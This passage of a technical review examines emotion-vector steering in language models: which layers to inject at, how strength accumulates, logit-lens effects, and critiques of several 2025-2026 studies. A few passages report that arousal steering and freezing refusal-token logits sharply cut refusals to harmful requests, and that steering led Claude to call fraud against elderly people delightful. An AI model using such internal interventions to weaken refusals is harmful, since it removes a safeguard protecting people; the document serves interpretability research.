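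That is a good argument against setting α = 1 in the second formula, but not against the formula itself, since α = 0.14 would add nearly the same amount. The choice of unit matters more when the ratio between the two lengths changes with depth, but in Zhou's three layers the ratio was apparently stable at about 14 or 15%.

Scaling a vector to the size of the residual stream may not keep its strength comparable over a wide range of layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the natural length of its vectors varied more than 100-fold across layers. It therefore set the strength by how much activations ordinarily vary along the vector's direction. An added vector that is small relative to the stream can still push activations far outside their usual range at a layer where they vary little in that direction.

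Researchers can also compare layers by increasing the strength at each one until the model loses a fixed amount of ability. Raj chose strengths this way, allowing a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three standard tests, but only after fixing the layer. Applying the same rule to emotion vectors at every layer would show which layer produces the most emotion for a given loss of ability.

### Total dose over layers and tokens

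A strength that is safe at one layer can be far too strong when used at many layers, because the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. Deng added vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism to Qwen3.5-4B-Base at layers 9 to 20 and compared the norm of the residual stream with its usual value.

| Layer | Normal length | Length with added vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
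| 9 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 1.68 |
| 15 | 11.1 | 29.1 | 2.63 |
| 18 | 13.4 | 45.5 | 3.40 |
| 24 | 35.3 | 73.2 | 2.07 |
| 31 | 84.7 | 91.9 | 1.09 |

After one layer the stream was 9% longer than normal, but nine layers later it was 3.4 times as long. The ratio fell once the injections stopped and the ordinary additions caught up, but by then the model could no longer predict text. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia passages had risen from 15 to more than 120,000. The build-up was worse because the three vectors were similar (cosines of 0.74 to 0.87), so a single emotion vector would probably have done less damage.

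This matters when interpreting the best human test of emotion steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each of six emotions at every layer of a version of Llama-3-8B. They multiplied all the vectors by the same number, λ, and added them at all layers for each generated token. 190 people then rated the texts from 0 to 7. As λ rose from 0 to 0.35, the average fear rating of texts steered towards fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. The texts stayed comprehensible up to about λ = 0.15 and became less so above that.

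The study adds an emotion vector scaled by λ = 0.15 at each of the model's 32 layers, so the additions accumulate. If the vectors all had the same length and direction, and the layers left them unchanged, the total would be 32 × 0.15 = 4.8 times the length of one vector. If they were all perpendicular, it would be only √32 × 0.15 ≈ 0.85 times that length. The actual total depends on how much the direction changes between layers, which the study did not measure. Diallo and colleagues warn that the effect of λ depends strongly on the number of layers. The same λ may have almost no effect in a single-layer experiment.

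A vector added to the prompt reaches the reply through attention, which averages over tokens instead of summing them. If the tokens that contain the vector have half of the attention weight, the average includes about half a dose, and adding the vector to every token can at most double that. The vector also has an indirect effect over the course of a reply, because a fearful sentence stays in the context and makes the next one more likely to be fearful, even if the injection stops.

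Published strengths are therefore hard to compare. The Claude study, for example, applied a relative strength of 0.5 at several middle layers at once, but only to the words that described certain activities. Applying the same strength to every token of a long reply would be a much larger intervention.

### A checklist for layer comparisons

These questions help to judge any claim that an emotion vector works better at one layer than at another.

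1. Did the researchers add one fixed vector or extract a fresh one at each layer? If it was fixed, a weak effect far from the layer it came from may only mean that the direction was wrong.
2. Did the fresh vectors come from the same texts, tokens and baseline? Van der Ben and colleagues got clearer valence directions from one set of stories than from another, in both models.
3. What was the relative strength at each layer? A coefficient alone does not answer this. One also needs the lengths of the vector and the stream, and the tokens used to measure them.
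4. How many layers received a vector at the same time, and did the injection cover the prompt, the reply or both?
5. Did the researchers try several strengths at each layer? With only one, a layer can look ineffective because the dose was too low, or harmful because it was too high.
6. Did they compare the emotion with the loss of fluency? A layer that produces more fear at the price of broken sentences is not obviously better.
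7. Did they also add random vectors of the same length at each layer? In Raj's experiments, random vectors had almost no effect on the targeted behaviours. If they do change the emotional tone at some layer, the emotion vector deserves less of the credit there.

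## Adding an emotion vector near the output

An added emotion vector is easiest to analyse after the last layer. Only a rescaling step and the unembedding remain at that point, so we can calculate exactly how the vector changes the probabilities for the next word.

### A fixed bias on every token

Leave the rescaling aside for now. The logit of token i is the dot product uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is the token's row in the unembedding and h is the residual stream at the last token. Adding αv to the stream gives

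uᵢ · (h + αv) = uᵢ · h + α(uᵢ · v)

The second term does not contain h, so the vector raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the model is writing.

Suppose the model has to continue "After the meeting came the" and is choosing between three words. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next word | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
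| report | 4 | 0 | 4 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| party | 2 | −2 | 0 | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| tears | 0 | +4 | 4 | 1.6% | 49.5% |

The vector multiplies the odds of "tears" against "report" by e⁴, or about 55, in every context, but the change in probability depends on the starting logits. If the text had been about quarterly sales and "report" had started with a logit of 12, the same vector would have raised "tears" from 0.0006% to 0.03%, and the model would still almost always write "report". Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) point out this dependence in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, for last-layer vectors they trained to improve mathematical reasoning. For emotion, this means a late injection has the most effect where an emotional word was already plausible.

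The vector also can't set each token's bias separately. It has a few thousand entries, while a current model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so tokens with similar unembedding rows get similar biases. Adding one token's own row makes that token more likely, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes, but it also raises the logit of every token whose row points in a similar direction.

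### What the final normalisation changes

Most current models divide the stream by its root mean square, r(h), before the unembedding. This is the stream's length divided by the square root of its number of entries. They also multiply each entry by a learned weight, which we can absorb into uᵢ. The logit after injection is then

new logit = s × (old logit + α(uᵢ · v) / r(h)), with s = r(h) / r(h + αv)

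The bias now shrinks as the stream gets longer, unless the strength is set relative to the stream's length at each token.

The factor s multiplies all the logits, including those of words unrelated to the emotion. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and just as long, s is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If one suitable word leads each of 100,000 unsuitable tokens by 15 logits, and the vector favours none of them, this scaling shrinks the lead to 10.6. The suitable word's probability then falls from 97% to 29% because there are so many unsuitable tokens. At a relative strength of 20%, it falls only to 96%. A very strong late injection can break sentences just by flattening the distribution, and a random vector of the same length would do similar damage.

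Normalisation also limits the effect of a very large α. As α grows, each logit approaches (uᵢ · v) / r(v), which does not depend on h. The model then draws every word from the same distribution, whatever the prompt was.

### Injection at prompt tokens

A vector added after the last layer at a prompt token before the final one cannot affect the reply. In a 200-token prompt, for example, tokens 1 to 199 affect the first word of the reply only through attention, and each layer's attention reads the residual streams output by the layer below. No layer reads the output of the last layer, so vectors added there at tokens 1 to 199 change only the model's predictions for tokens 2 to 200, which the prompt already contains.

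Only the injection at token 200 matters, because it changes the first word of the reply. During the reply, the vectors added for the first nine words likewise have no direct effect on the tenth, and the direct effect ends as soon as the researcher stops injecting. The Claude experiment added emotion vectors only to the words describing certain activities, so it would have shown no effect at the last layer.

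A vector added one layer lower has a different effect because it still passes through a complete layer. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the model's accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, and the vector one layer below raised it to 36.9%. When they added the lower vector after the final layer instead of before it, it helped only about as much as the last-layer vector. When they skipped only the final layer's attention, more than half of the gain remained. Most of the extra benefit therefore came from the feed-forward part, whose response to the same added vector can vary with context.

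### How sampled words change the rest of the reply

A bias on single words can still change what a whole reply is about, because the model appends each word to the text and reads it at the next step. If it writes "After the meeting came the tears", its next sentence will probably be about who was crying and why. The model's ordinary layers produce that explanation from a word the injection made more likely.

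Sinii and colleagues found that the largest effect of their last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step" and the vector helped much less. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector kept affecting later words, where it was no longer useful. These vectors were trained on mathematics, so the first word may account for quite a different share of an emotion vector's effect.

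Small biases also add up over a reply because they apply at every token. If each token has a 1% chance of being an emotional word, a 50-token reply has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. At 4% per token, that chance rises to 87%. This calculation leaves out the effect of emotional words already in the text on later tokens.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested how much a fixed bias can change a model's output when it can be set freely for every token in the vocabulary. They learned one set of biases per task and added it at every step. In Llama 3.1 8B, the biases raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 30.3% to 33.1%, mainly by favouring the formatting and phrases typical of correct solutions. A second set, learned to shorten the answers, cut their length by 8%, whereas fine-tuning the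 model cut it by half. A fixed bias can make certain wording more common, but it cannot target the unnecessary steps in a particular solution. By the same reasoning, a fear vector added near the output can make frightened words more common, but any reason for the fear has to come from the prompt, the words already written or the model's processing of them.

The feedback also explains a typical failure, the repetition of emotional words. A fixed bias does not weaken once an emotional word has appeared, and the word's presence in the text may make it still more likely. *Affect-LM* (Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues, 2017) studied an early system of this kind, a recurrent network (an older type of language model) trained on telephone conversations, with an emotion term added to its word logits. Human raters judged sentences generated at several strengths of this term. Grammar became significantly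 worse only at the highest strength for positive and general negative emotion, and at the two highest for sadness and anxiety. It did not change significantly for anger. According to the paper, the output at infinite strength would consist of emotional words with no grammar.

A sample in *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (2020) comes close to that limit. With anxiety set high, Affect-LM continues "there exists" with a few phrases about worry and death, then repeats "fear factor" until the sample ends. The phrase probably comes from callers discussing the television show of that name, in which case the bias towards "fear" introduced a topic as well as an emotion.

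Damage from biased logits can also rise suddenly. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) describes adding the word statistics of a writing style to the logits. With *Don Quixote* as the style, the unmodified model's perplexity on the resulting text fell from 43 to 21 at a weight of 0.1, but exceeded 1,500 at a weight of 0.8. Fluent but unusual text also raises perplexity, though a value that high very likely reflects broken sentences.

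### The words that emotion vectors favour

Applying the logit lens to an emotion vector v gives the dot products uᵢ · v from the derivation above. For each of 12 emotion vectors from Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues list the five tokens whose logits the vector raises most and the five whose logits it lowers most. The table shows some of the tokens that are complete words.

| Vector | Raised most | Lowered most |
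|---|---|---|
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting | silence, anger, angry |
| Loving | treasure, loved, loving | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |
| Calm | relax, thought, enjoyed | desperate |
| Afraid | panic, terror | enthusiasm, enjoyed |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement, the exclamation mark |

Many of the words that an emotion vector makes more likely name the emotion or a similar one, although the stories used to make the vector did not name it. Other changes in word choice would be less obvious. A reply with fewer exclamation marks sounds flatter even if its subject stays the same. A writer who uses "supposedly" and "allegedly" less often sounds less suspicious. The "desperate" vector makes "bankrupt" more likely, which could turn a story about a missed train into one about money.

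These lists only partly show what late injection would do in Claude. The vectors come from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the later layers would normally add their own effects. A vector extracted at the last layer might favour different words.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama 3.1 8B's predictions through its upper layers while steering it. They derived one direction for valence and one for arousal from the vectors for 27 emotions, and added these directions at every layer. They applied the logit lens to layers 18 through 31 (the final layer). The table shows the top two tokens for harmful requests at the highest steering strength.

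| Layer | More pleasant | Less pleasant | More aroused | Less aroused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | "OMPI", "unfortunately" | "edException", "orrow" | "REC", "ecycle" | "ære", "'gc" |
| 24 | "Sounds", "here" | "I", a Chinese word for carefulness | "Here", "here" | "odb", "imli" |
| 30 | "Sounds", "Here" | "I", "Warning" | Bold-text marker, "Here" | "ymax", "I" |
| 31 | "I", "That" | "I", bold-text marker | Bold-text marker, "The" | "I", "It" |

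The tokens at the final layer are ordinary ways to begin a reply, and none of them names an emotion. But a different first word can accompany a change from complying to refusing. In this model, 83% of refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", compared with under 5% of the replies that complied.

The results in the table come from an extreme steering strength. At that strength, 29% to 71% of replies in these refusal tests were abnormal under arousal steering, as were at least 84% under steering towards unpleasantness. Moderate strengths provide better evidence. Increasing arousal by 0.30 lowered the total probability of typical refusal words at the first position from 89.6% to 65.4%, and the refusal rate fell by a similar amount, from 86.5% to 59.5%.

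That parallel doesn't prove that the first word caused the refusal, because steering at every layer could have changed both the model's plan and the first word. To test this, Sun and colleagues recorded the logits of 21 typical refusal and compliance tokens at the first position and held them at those values for the rest of the reply. Without any steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. But random tokens may be a poor control, because most start with low logits and freezing them does little. A word such as "I" has a very high logit at the start of a refusal, and holding it there could make the model write "I" repeatedly, which a classifier might not count as refusing. A fairer control would freeze common words with equally high logits.

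The unembedding gives mixed evidence on whether the valence and arousal directions act directly on refusal and compliance words, as they would in a last-layer injection. The rows for refusal words average −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, and those for compliance words average +0.012 and about 0. The gap is about three times as wide for valence as for arousal, so valence should have the larger direct effect, but arousal gave cleaner control over refusals in the experiments. The paper also gives the direction of the gap as 256°, which would make arousal the larger part and does not match its own averages. If the averages are right, much of arousal's effect must come from how the layers process the added vector before it reaches the unembedding.

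### EmoVec at the final layer

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) present a method called EmoVec and report the largest test so far of emotion injection at the final layer. They wrote 160 scenarios for each of eight emotions, with help from a language model, and used half to extract the vectors and half for testing. In one anger scenario, your partner has spent much of the emergency fund without asking, and the question is how you feel inside. To extract the vectors, they had the model answer each question once neutrally and once with vivid emotion, then took the difference between the two answers' average activations.

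In the main test, they added the resulting vector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by α, to the final residual stream at every step of the reply. GPT-4o then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed the target emotion. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also measured how similar the steered replies were to the unsteered ones, using a sentence-embedding model and GPT-4o.

| α | Emotion, Qwen2.5-7B | Emotion, Llama 3.1 8B | Emotion, Qwen2.5-70B | Embedding similarity, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o similarity, Qwen2.5-7B |
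|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 77.5 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

At α = 50, the average emotion score was 12 to 15 points (17% to 21%) above its starting value. Individual emotions varied more. In the largest model, sadness rose from 61 to 91 while trust did not change.

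The scores start near 70 because the scenarios are already emotional and ask about feelings. Words such as "furious" are therefore plausible before any injection, which is when a fixed bias works best. The results show that late injection can make the model express a fitting emotion more strongly, but not that it can bring emotion into a neutral text. GPT-4o was also instructed to award points for emotional words, which a late bias supplies directly. Its ratings agreed fairly well with two human annotators' ratings overall (a correlation of 0.75), but less well for sadness (0.57), the emotion with the largest single gain.

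Content changed noticeably at the highest strength, but the similarity scores are hard to interpret because the model generated its words partly at random. Two unsteered replies to the same question would also differ, yet the starting values of 1.000 and 100 apparently compare each reply with itself. Some of the drop to 0.918 at α = 5 may be ordinary variation. Comparing two unsteered replies would show how much.

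Yong and colleagues state that fluency is largely preserved but report no fluency score. The closest evidence is a separate test on 500 mental-health consultations, in which a small network set the emotion and strength for each case. Semantic completeness, a rating that includes coherence, hardly changed in either of the two smaller models (76.2 before and after in Llama, 85.0 and 84.5 in Qwen), while emotional richness rose by 11 to 13 points. This suggests the text stayed coherent at the strengths the network chose, but it is only weak evidence for fluency at α = 50.

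Another problem is that the equations remove the emotion each vector is meant to represent. For each emotion, they subtract the average difference between emotional and neutral answers from every individual difference. They then remove the main directions of variation that all the emotions share, and take the largest remaining direction as the emotion vector. But the average difference is itself the usual emotion vector. Suppose two fear scenarios shift the activations by (4, 4) and (2, 4). Subtracting their mean, (3, 4), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which describe how the scenarios differ but not the fear they had in common. The sign of the remaining direction is also arbitrary, so adding it could as easily reduce an emotion as increase it.

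The software probably does something different from the equations. Yong and colleagues' plot of the processed differences shows a separate cluster for each emotion. If they had subtracted each emotion's own mean, all eight clusters would have the same centre. Subtracting the average over all emotions, as the Claude study did, would produce separate clusters and a usable vector. The published code should show which version produced the scores.

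The researchers chose the final layer based on a probe that did not test these emotions. They trained classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's activations to distinguish depressed users' social media posts from those of a control group. A depressed person can write a cheerful or neutral post, and the two groups may write about different subjects, so this label is a poor substitute for labels for anger or surprise. Even for depression, according to the appendix, accuracy plateaued in the final third of the layers, which gives no clear reason to prefer the last one.

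EmoVec does not test injection at any other layer or a random vector of the same length. If the vectors are what the authors describe, its scores support the claim that a final-layer bias can intensify emotion that already suits the prompt, but they cannot show that the final layer is a better place for it than any other. The result may also not carry over to neutral prompts. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found that a joy vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had no more effect on such prompts than a random one.

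## Adding an emotion vector in the early and middle layers

When we add an emotion vector after the last layer, we can calculate in advance how the logits will change. If we add it at layer 10 of 28, the remaining 18 layers process the altered residual stream before the model picks a word. Those layers may cancel the vector's effect or transform it so that the model expresses the emotion indirectly, for example by describing a trembling hand.

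### What later layers do to a small injection

Let F be the function that takes the residual stream at the injection layer to the residual stream after the last layer. For a small injection αv,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. This is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in output entry i for each unit of change in input entry j.

Each layer adds its own output to the stream, so the Jacobian of a single layer is I + B. The identity matrix I passes the injected vector on unchanged, and B describes how the layer's output changes in response to it. The table uses invented numbers for a model with one layer left after the injection. The first entry of each vector stands for fear and the second for caution, and the injected vector is (1, 0).

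| What the layer adds in response | Change at the output | Effect on the vector |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | None |
| (−0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | Shrinks it |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Turns fear into caution |
| (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | Amplifies it |

When several layers remain, J is the product of their matrices, so small effects compound. If every layer shrinks the vector by 5%, it keeps 86% of its length after three layers but only 36% after 20. If every layer lengthens it by 5%, it grows to 1.16 times its original length after three layers and 2.65 times after 20.

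A vector added in an early layer can also lose influence without any later layer cancelling it, because the residual stream grows. Deng found that the stream in Qwen3.5-4B-Base was five times as long at layer 10 as at the first layer, so a vector added at the first layer with 50% of the stream's length would have only 10% of its length at layer 10.

J depends on the text, because the text determines the attention weights and which feed-forward neurons are active. A fear vector added in a middle layer could therefore favour "footsteps" in a ghost story and "penalty" in a question about taxes, while one added in the final layer favours the same words in every context.

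Attention also lets the vector affect other tokens. If a researcher adds it at one token of the prompt, every later token can pick up part of it in any layer above the injection. Adding it at a lower layer leaves more layers where this can happen.

All of this assumes a small injection, where doubling α doubles the change at the output. A large injection can redirect attention and switch neurons on or off, and then the original J no longer applies. Much of the steering in Claude used a relative strength of 0.5, which is not small.

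Wang and colleagues measured part of the Jacobian in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They added a small vector to the output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time, along that part's emotion direction, and recorded how far the last token's final vector moved along a reference direction for the same emotion. They scored each part by dividing this shift by the size of the added vector, which gives the dot product of the reference direction and Jv. The ranking of the parts hardly changed with the size of the added vector, as the linear account predicts when that vector is small. They used the scores to choose which neurons and attention heads to modify, but did not publish them layer by layer.

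Their reference direction is an average over layers 21 to 25. In the deeper layers, the directions for the same emotion mostly had cosines above 0.90 with each other and never below 0.85. A vector from one late layer of this model should therefore still point roughly the right way a few layers later, but this may not be true of a vector from an early layer.

If this account is right, an emotion vector added in the early layers should either fade in later layers or damage basic processing, because the model has not yet computed what the words mean and every later layer depends on the result. If the vector is added in the middle layers, the later layers should be able to turn the emotion into wording that suits the text.

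### Measuring fluency, tone and content

Testing these predictions takes more than one score. The replies below are invented answers to a request for two lines about missing a train.

| Reply | Fluency | Tone | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| I missed the train and waited for the next one. | Good | Neutral | As without steering |
| I missed the train and stood there shaking until the next one came. | Good | Fearful | Nearly the same events |
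| I missed the train because a man had followed me from the house. | Good | Fearful | A new event |
| Afraid the train afraid afraid the afraid. | Broken | Fearful words | Lost |

An emotion classifier might give its highest fear score to the last reply, so a tone score alone can make a broken model look well steered.

Researchers usually measure fluency with ratings of grammar and coherence, or with perplexity under a separate, unsteered model. Perplexity can mislead because a sentence that repeats itself is easy to predict and may score well. For speech, they usually use word error rate instead, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a speech recogniser's transcript divided by the number of words in the script. This measures intelligibility, which is only part of fluency.

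Researchers measure tone with human raters, a classifier or another language model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether a reply's style matched the target emotion, and told it to consider tone and attitude instead of whether the content was good or bad. Tak and colleagues compared the logits of 13 emotion words, which measures the emotion the model attributes to a description but not how the model writes.

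Content is the hardest to score. Similarity between the sentence embeddings of steered and unsteered replies is easy to compute, but it can fall just because the tone changed. It is more informative to ask a rater whether the steered reply still covers the same events or still answers the question. For both measures, the baseline is the difference between two unsteered replies to the same prompt.

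No published study appears to have measured all three outcomes at every depth of a text model. The available studies each cover one or two, often at a single group of layers.

### Turning an appraisal into an emotion

The clearest layer-by-layer evidence in text comes from Tak and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.2 1B with appraisals as well as emotions. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of a situation, such as how pleasant it is or who caused it. Appraisal theory in psychology holds that these evaluations produce emotions. For example, people tend to feel angry about an unpleasant event if someone else is responsible and guilty if they are responsible themselves.

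The people who wrote the event descriptions had rated their own appraisals of the events from 1 to 5. The strawberry cobbler event was rated 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the degree to which someone else was responsible. The event involving the housemate with the knife was rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. For each appraisal and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the rating and used the probe's weights as the appraisal vector.

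Appraisals overlap, since people often blame others for unpleasant events. The researchers therefore removed from each appraisal vector the part that a combination of the others could reproduce. They scaled the remainder to length 1, multiplied it by β and added it to the residual stream. Then they checked which of the 13 emotion words got the highest logit.

At layer 9 of 16, the answers changed much as the theory predicts. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. Raising other-agency produced more anger, and lowering it produced more guilt. Combining changes also worked. Raising pleasantness while lowering other-agency at layers 9 to 11 increased pride and eliminated joy from the answers.

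They repeated this at every layer for pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. In a separate experiment, they took emotion vectors from the emotion probe's weights and added them to three layers at a time.

| Vector added | Early layers | Layers 9 to 11 | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Answers change, but often implausibly | Answers change as the theory predicts | Answers change much less |
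| Emotion | Little success | Success rises sharply after layer 9 | Works, especially at high strength |

The last column supports the second prediction. An emotion vector can work near the output because it directly favours an emotion word. An appraisal vector needs later layers to turn "pleasant, and not because of anyone else" into "pride". Seven such layers remain after layer 9, but hardly any remain near the output. By the final layer, the appraisal vectors are almost perpendicular to the emotion vectors, so adding one does little to favour any emotion word.

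Strength is a possible confound because β was the same at every layer. If the norm of the residual stream grew with depth, as it usually does, the appraisal vectors added in late layers were weaker relative to the stream. But the emotion vectors also had a fixed length and still worked in late layers, so lower relative strength is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The early-layer results fit the first prediction, though not quite for the reason the researchers suggest, which is that later layers overwrite an early change. Overwriting could explain why early emotion vectors did little, but not why early appraisal vectors changed the answers, sometimes in the wrong direction. Strongly raising pleasantness in the early layers made joy and pride less common, which could not have happened if later layers had overwritten the vector.

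The early appraisal directions may have been poor. The probes could barely predict the ratings from the early layers, so their weights may have captured word choice or sentence structure instead. With β fixed, these vectors also had the highest relative strength. They may have disturbed the processing of the prompt without adding any pleasantness.

It is harder to explain why the early emotion vectors fail. If layer 5 and layer 10 represented fear in the same direction, a vector added at layer 5 would still be in the residual stream at layer 10 unless something cancelled it. So either the layers in between shrink or rotate the vector, or later layers don't use the direction the probe found at layer 5. Adding the layer 10 vector at layer 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

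### Emotional replies from layers 11 to 20

Wang and colleagues tested whether a middle-layer injection can set the tone of a reply. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 480 new everyday events with no instruction about emotion. At each of layers 11 to 20, of 28, they added that layer's emotion vector to the last token of the user's message:

h′ = h + 8 × RMS(h) × v̂

In this model, h has 3,072 entries, so its root mean square, RMS(h), is its length divided by about 55. The relative strength at each of the ten layers was therefore 8/55, or roughly 14%. If the stream's length stayed constant, the ten additions would total about 1.4 times that length if they all pointed the same way, and about 0.46 times if they were all perpendicular. Both totals are well outside the range of small injections.

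The judge found the target emotion in 91.22% of the replies. The table compares the steered replies with those of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with replies to an instruction such as "Always reply in anger."

| Emotion | Llama, steered | Llama, instructed | Qwen, steered | Qwen, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 99.6% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| Surprise | 67.7% | 97.5% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
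| Fear | 96.9% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Sadness | 96.0% | 99.8% | 4.9% | 87.3% |
| Disgust | 93.8% | 99.4% | 3.7% | 88.3% |
| Anger | 93.3% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 95.8% |

The paper describes adding the vector only to the last token of the user's message. The vector could bias the first word of the reply directly, but could affect later words only through attention or the words already written. Adding it to the same token in the final layer would have biased only the first word. The result therefore fits the idea that attention spreads a vector added in the middle layers, unless the software also added the vector to each new token, as such code often does by default.

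The success rate is weak evidence about how depth affects steering, because the researchers steered only one group of layers. The rate also measures only tone. The researchers did not score the fluency of the steered replies or check whether they still addressed the event.

The Qwen results show how poorly a method can transfer between models. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to induce the four negative emotions to safety training that makes the model resist this kind of manipulation. But Qwen replied angrily 96% of the time when instructed to, so it can write angry text.

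Their other method also weakens this explanation. It boosts selected neurons and attention heads throughout the model instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. In Llama, this raised success to 99.65%. In Qwen, at double strength, it raised disgust from 4% to 100% and sadness from 5% to 57%, though anger reached only 18%. A general resistance to negative emotions would not allow 100% success for disgust. The middle layers of Qwen may have needed different vectors, a different strength or a different range of layers.

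With this second method, Qwen's replies sounded sad for 96% of the negative events but only 32% of the positive ones. The intervention evidently works better when the content already suits the emotion.

### Claude's stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues used middle-layer steering to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from working with a human as genuine partners to helping with fraud, and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders. They calculated a chess-style Elo score for each activity from the logits for "A" and "B". The scores ranged from 521 to 2,885.

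They then added an emotion vector to the words describing half of the activities, at a relative strength of 0.5 in several middle layers, and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally preferred one from 50% to 77% with "blissful" and to 15% with "hostile". The shifts are clear, but they equal only 9% and 13% of the gap between the least and most preferred activities.

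The effect extended beyond two emotions. Without steering, some emotion vectors were more active on preferred activities and others on disliked ones. Across 35 vectors, the strength of this relationship had a correlation of 0.85 with the effect of steering.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment at different layers for the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors. The correlation between vector activity and preference was about the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that attention heads in these layers compare the options using the emotional value of the words that describe them.

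This explains the weak effect in the late layers well, since by then attention has already collected what it needs from those words.

The weak effect in the early layers needs a different explanation, since the heads that compare the options come later and could still read the vector. If the researchers kept the relative strength at 0.5, an early vector would have been diluted as the residual stream grew, before it reached those heads. An early vector also mainly captures the connotations of words, which the heads may not use. Testing several strengths at each layer could show whether a stronger early vector makes up the difference.

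### When the tone changes the content

A preference score cannot show whether the model still understood the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore asked Claude to describe what some of the activities are like, while steering the words for the activity in the same middle layers. These are its answers about explaining complex scientific concepts in simple terms:

| Relative strength | "Blissful" vector | "Hostile" vector |
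|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Describes the activity and calls it wonderful | Describes the activity, much as without steering |
| 0.3 | Offers eagerly to explain science and the wonders of nature | Attacks the idea of simplifying science as a sign of ignorance |
| 0.5 | Talks cheerfully about nature and a sunny stroll | Insults the user without mentioning science |

The hostile answer at 0.3 is good evidence for the second prediction. The researchers added the vector to words in the prompt, so it could not raise the logits of rude words directly. Later layers had to carry it to the reply, where the hostility took a form that fit the topic.

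At 0.5, the sentences were still grammatical but no longer addressed the topic. The same thing happened with a question about defrauding elderly people. With "blissful" injected at a strength of 0.3, Claude called the fraud delightful, and at 0.5 it wrote about spreading happiness and never mentioned fraud. In these samples, stronger injection changed the tone first and then the content, while the text stayed fluent.

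This complicates the preference results, which also used a strength of 0.5. The model may have been choosing between an ordinary activity and a vaguely blissful one that it could no longer identify. The change in Elo would then reflect a preference for bliss over hostility more than a new attitude to the activity. The paper also plots the change in preference at several strengths, and the effect at 0.3 or below is safer to interpret.

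How much the content changes also depends on what the prompt leaves unspecified. In another test, the researchers steered a single layer, somewhat above the middle, at a strength of 0.5. They asked "How does he feel?" and began the answer with "He feels", without describing the man, so Claude had to invent him. Without steering, he was frustrated and had a slumped posture. With the "happy" vector, he had a wide smile. With "angry", he had clenched fists and bared teeth, and with "sad", he was on the floor of an empty room.

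These details suit the emotions, but they may not all come from the vector. The injection stopped at "He feels", and an unsteered model would probably also have added a smile after "absolutely elated".

The question "What just happened?" gave Claude much less room to invent, and the vectors changed the tone of its answers slightly and the content hardly at all. Under nearly all of the 12 vectors, Claude answered that it had no information. The "happy" vector added an exclamation mark and an offer to help, and the "angry" vector put the word "this" in capitals. None of the answers included events from the stories used to make the vectors.

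Small models have a narrower range of strengths that change the tone without making the text break down. In an informal experiment, a hobbyist added a fear vector at layer 7 of GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019. The prompt was about having read a roommate's private messages and wondering whether to confess. At a strength of 5, the text was still about the messages but became a story of romantic betrayal. At 10, it repeated that the narrator was confused, and at 15, that the narrator was angry.

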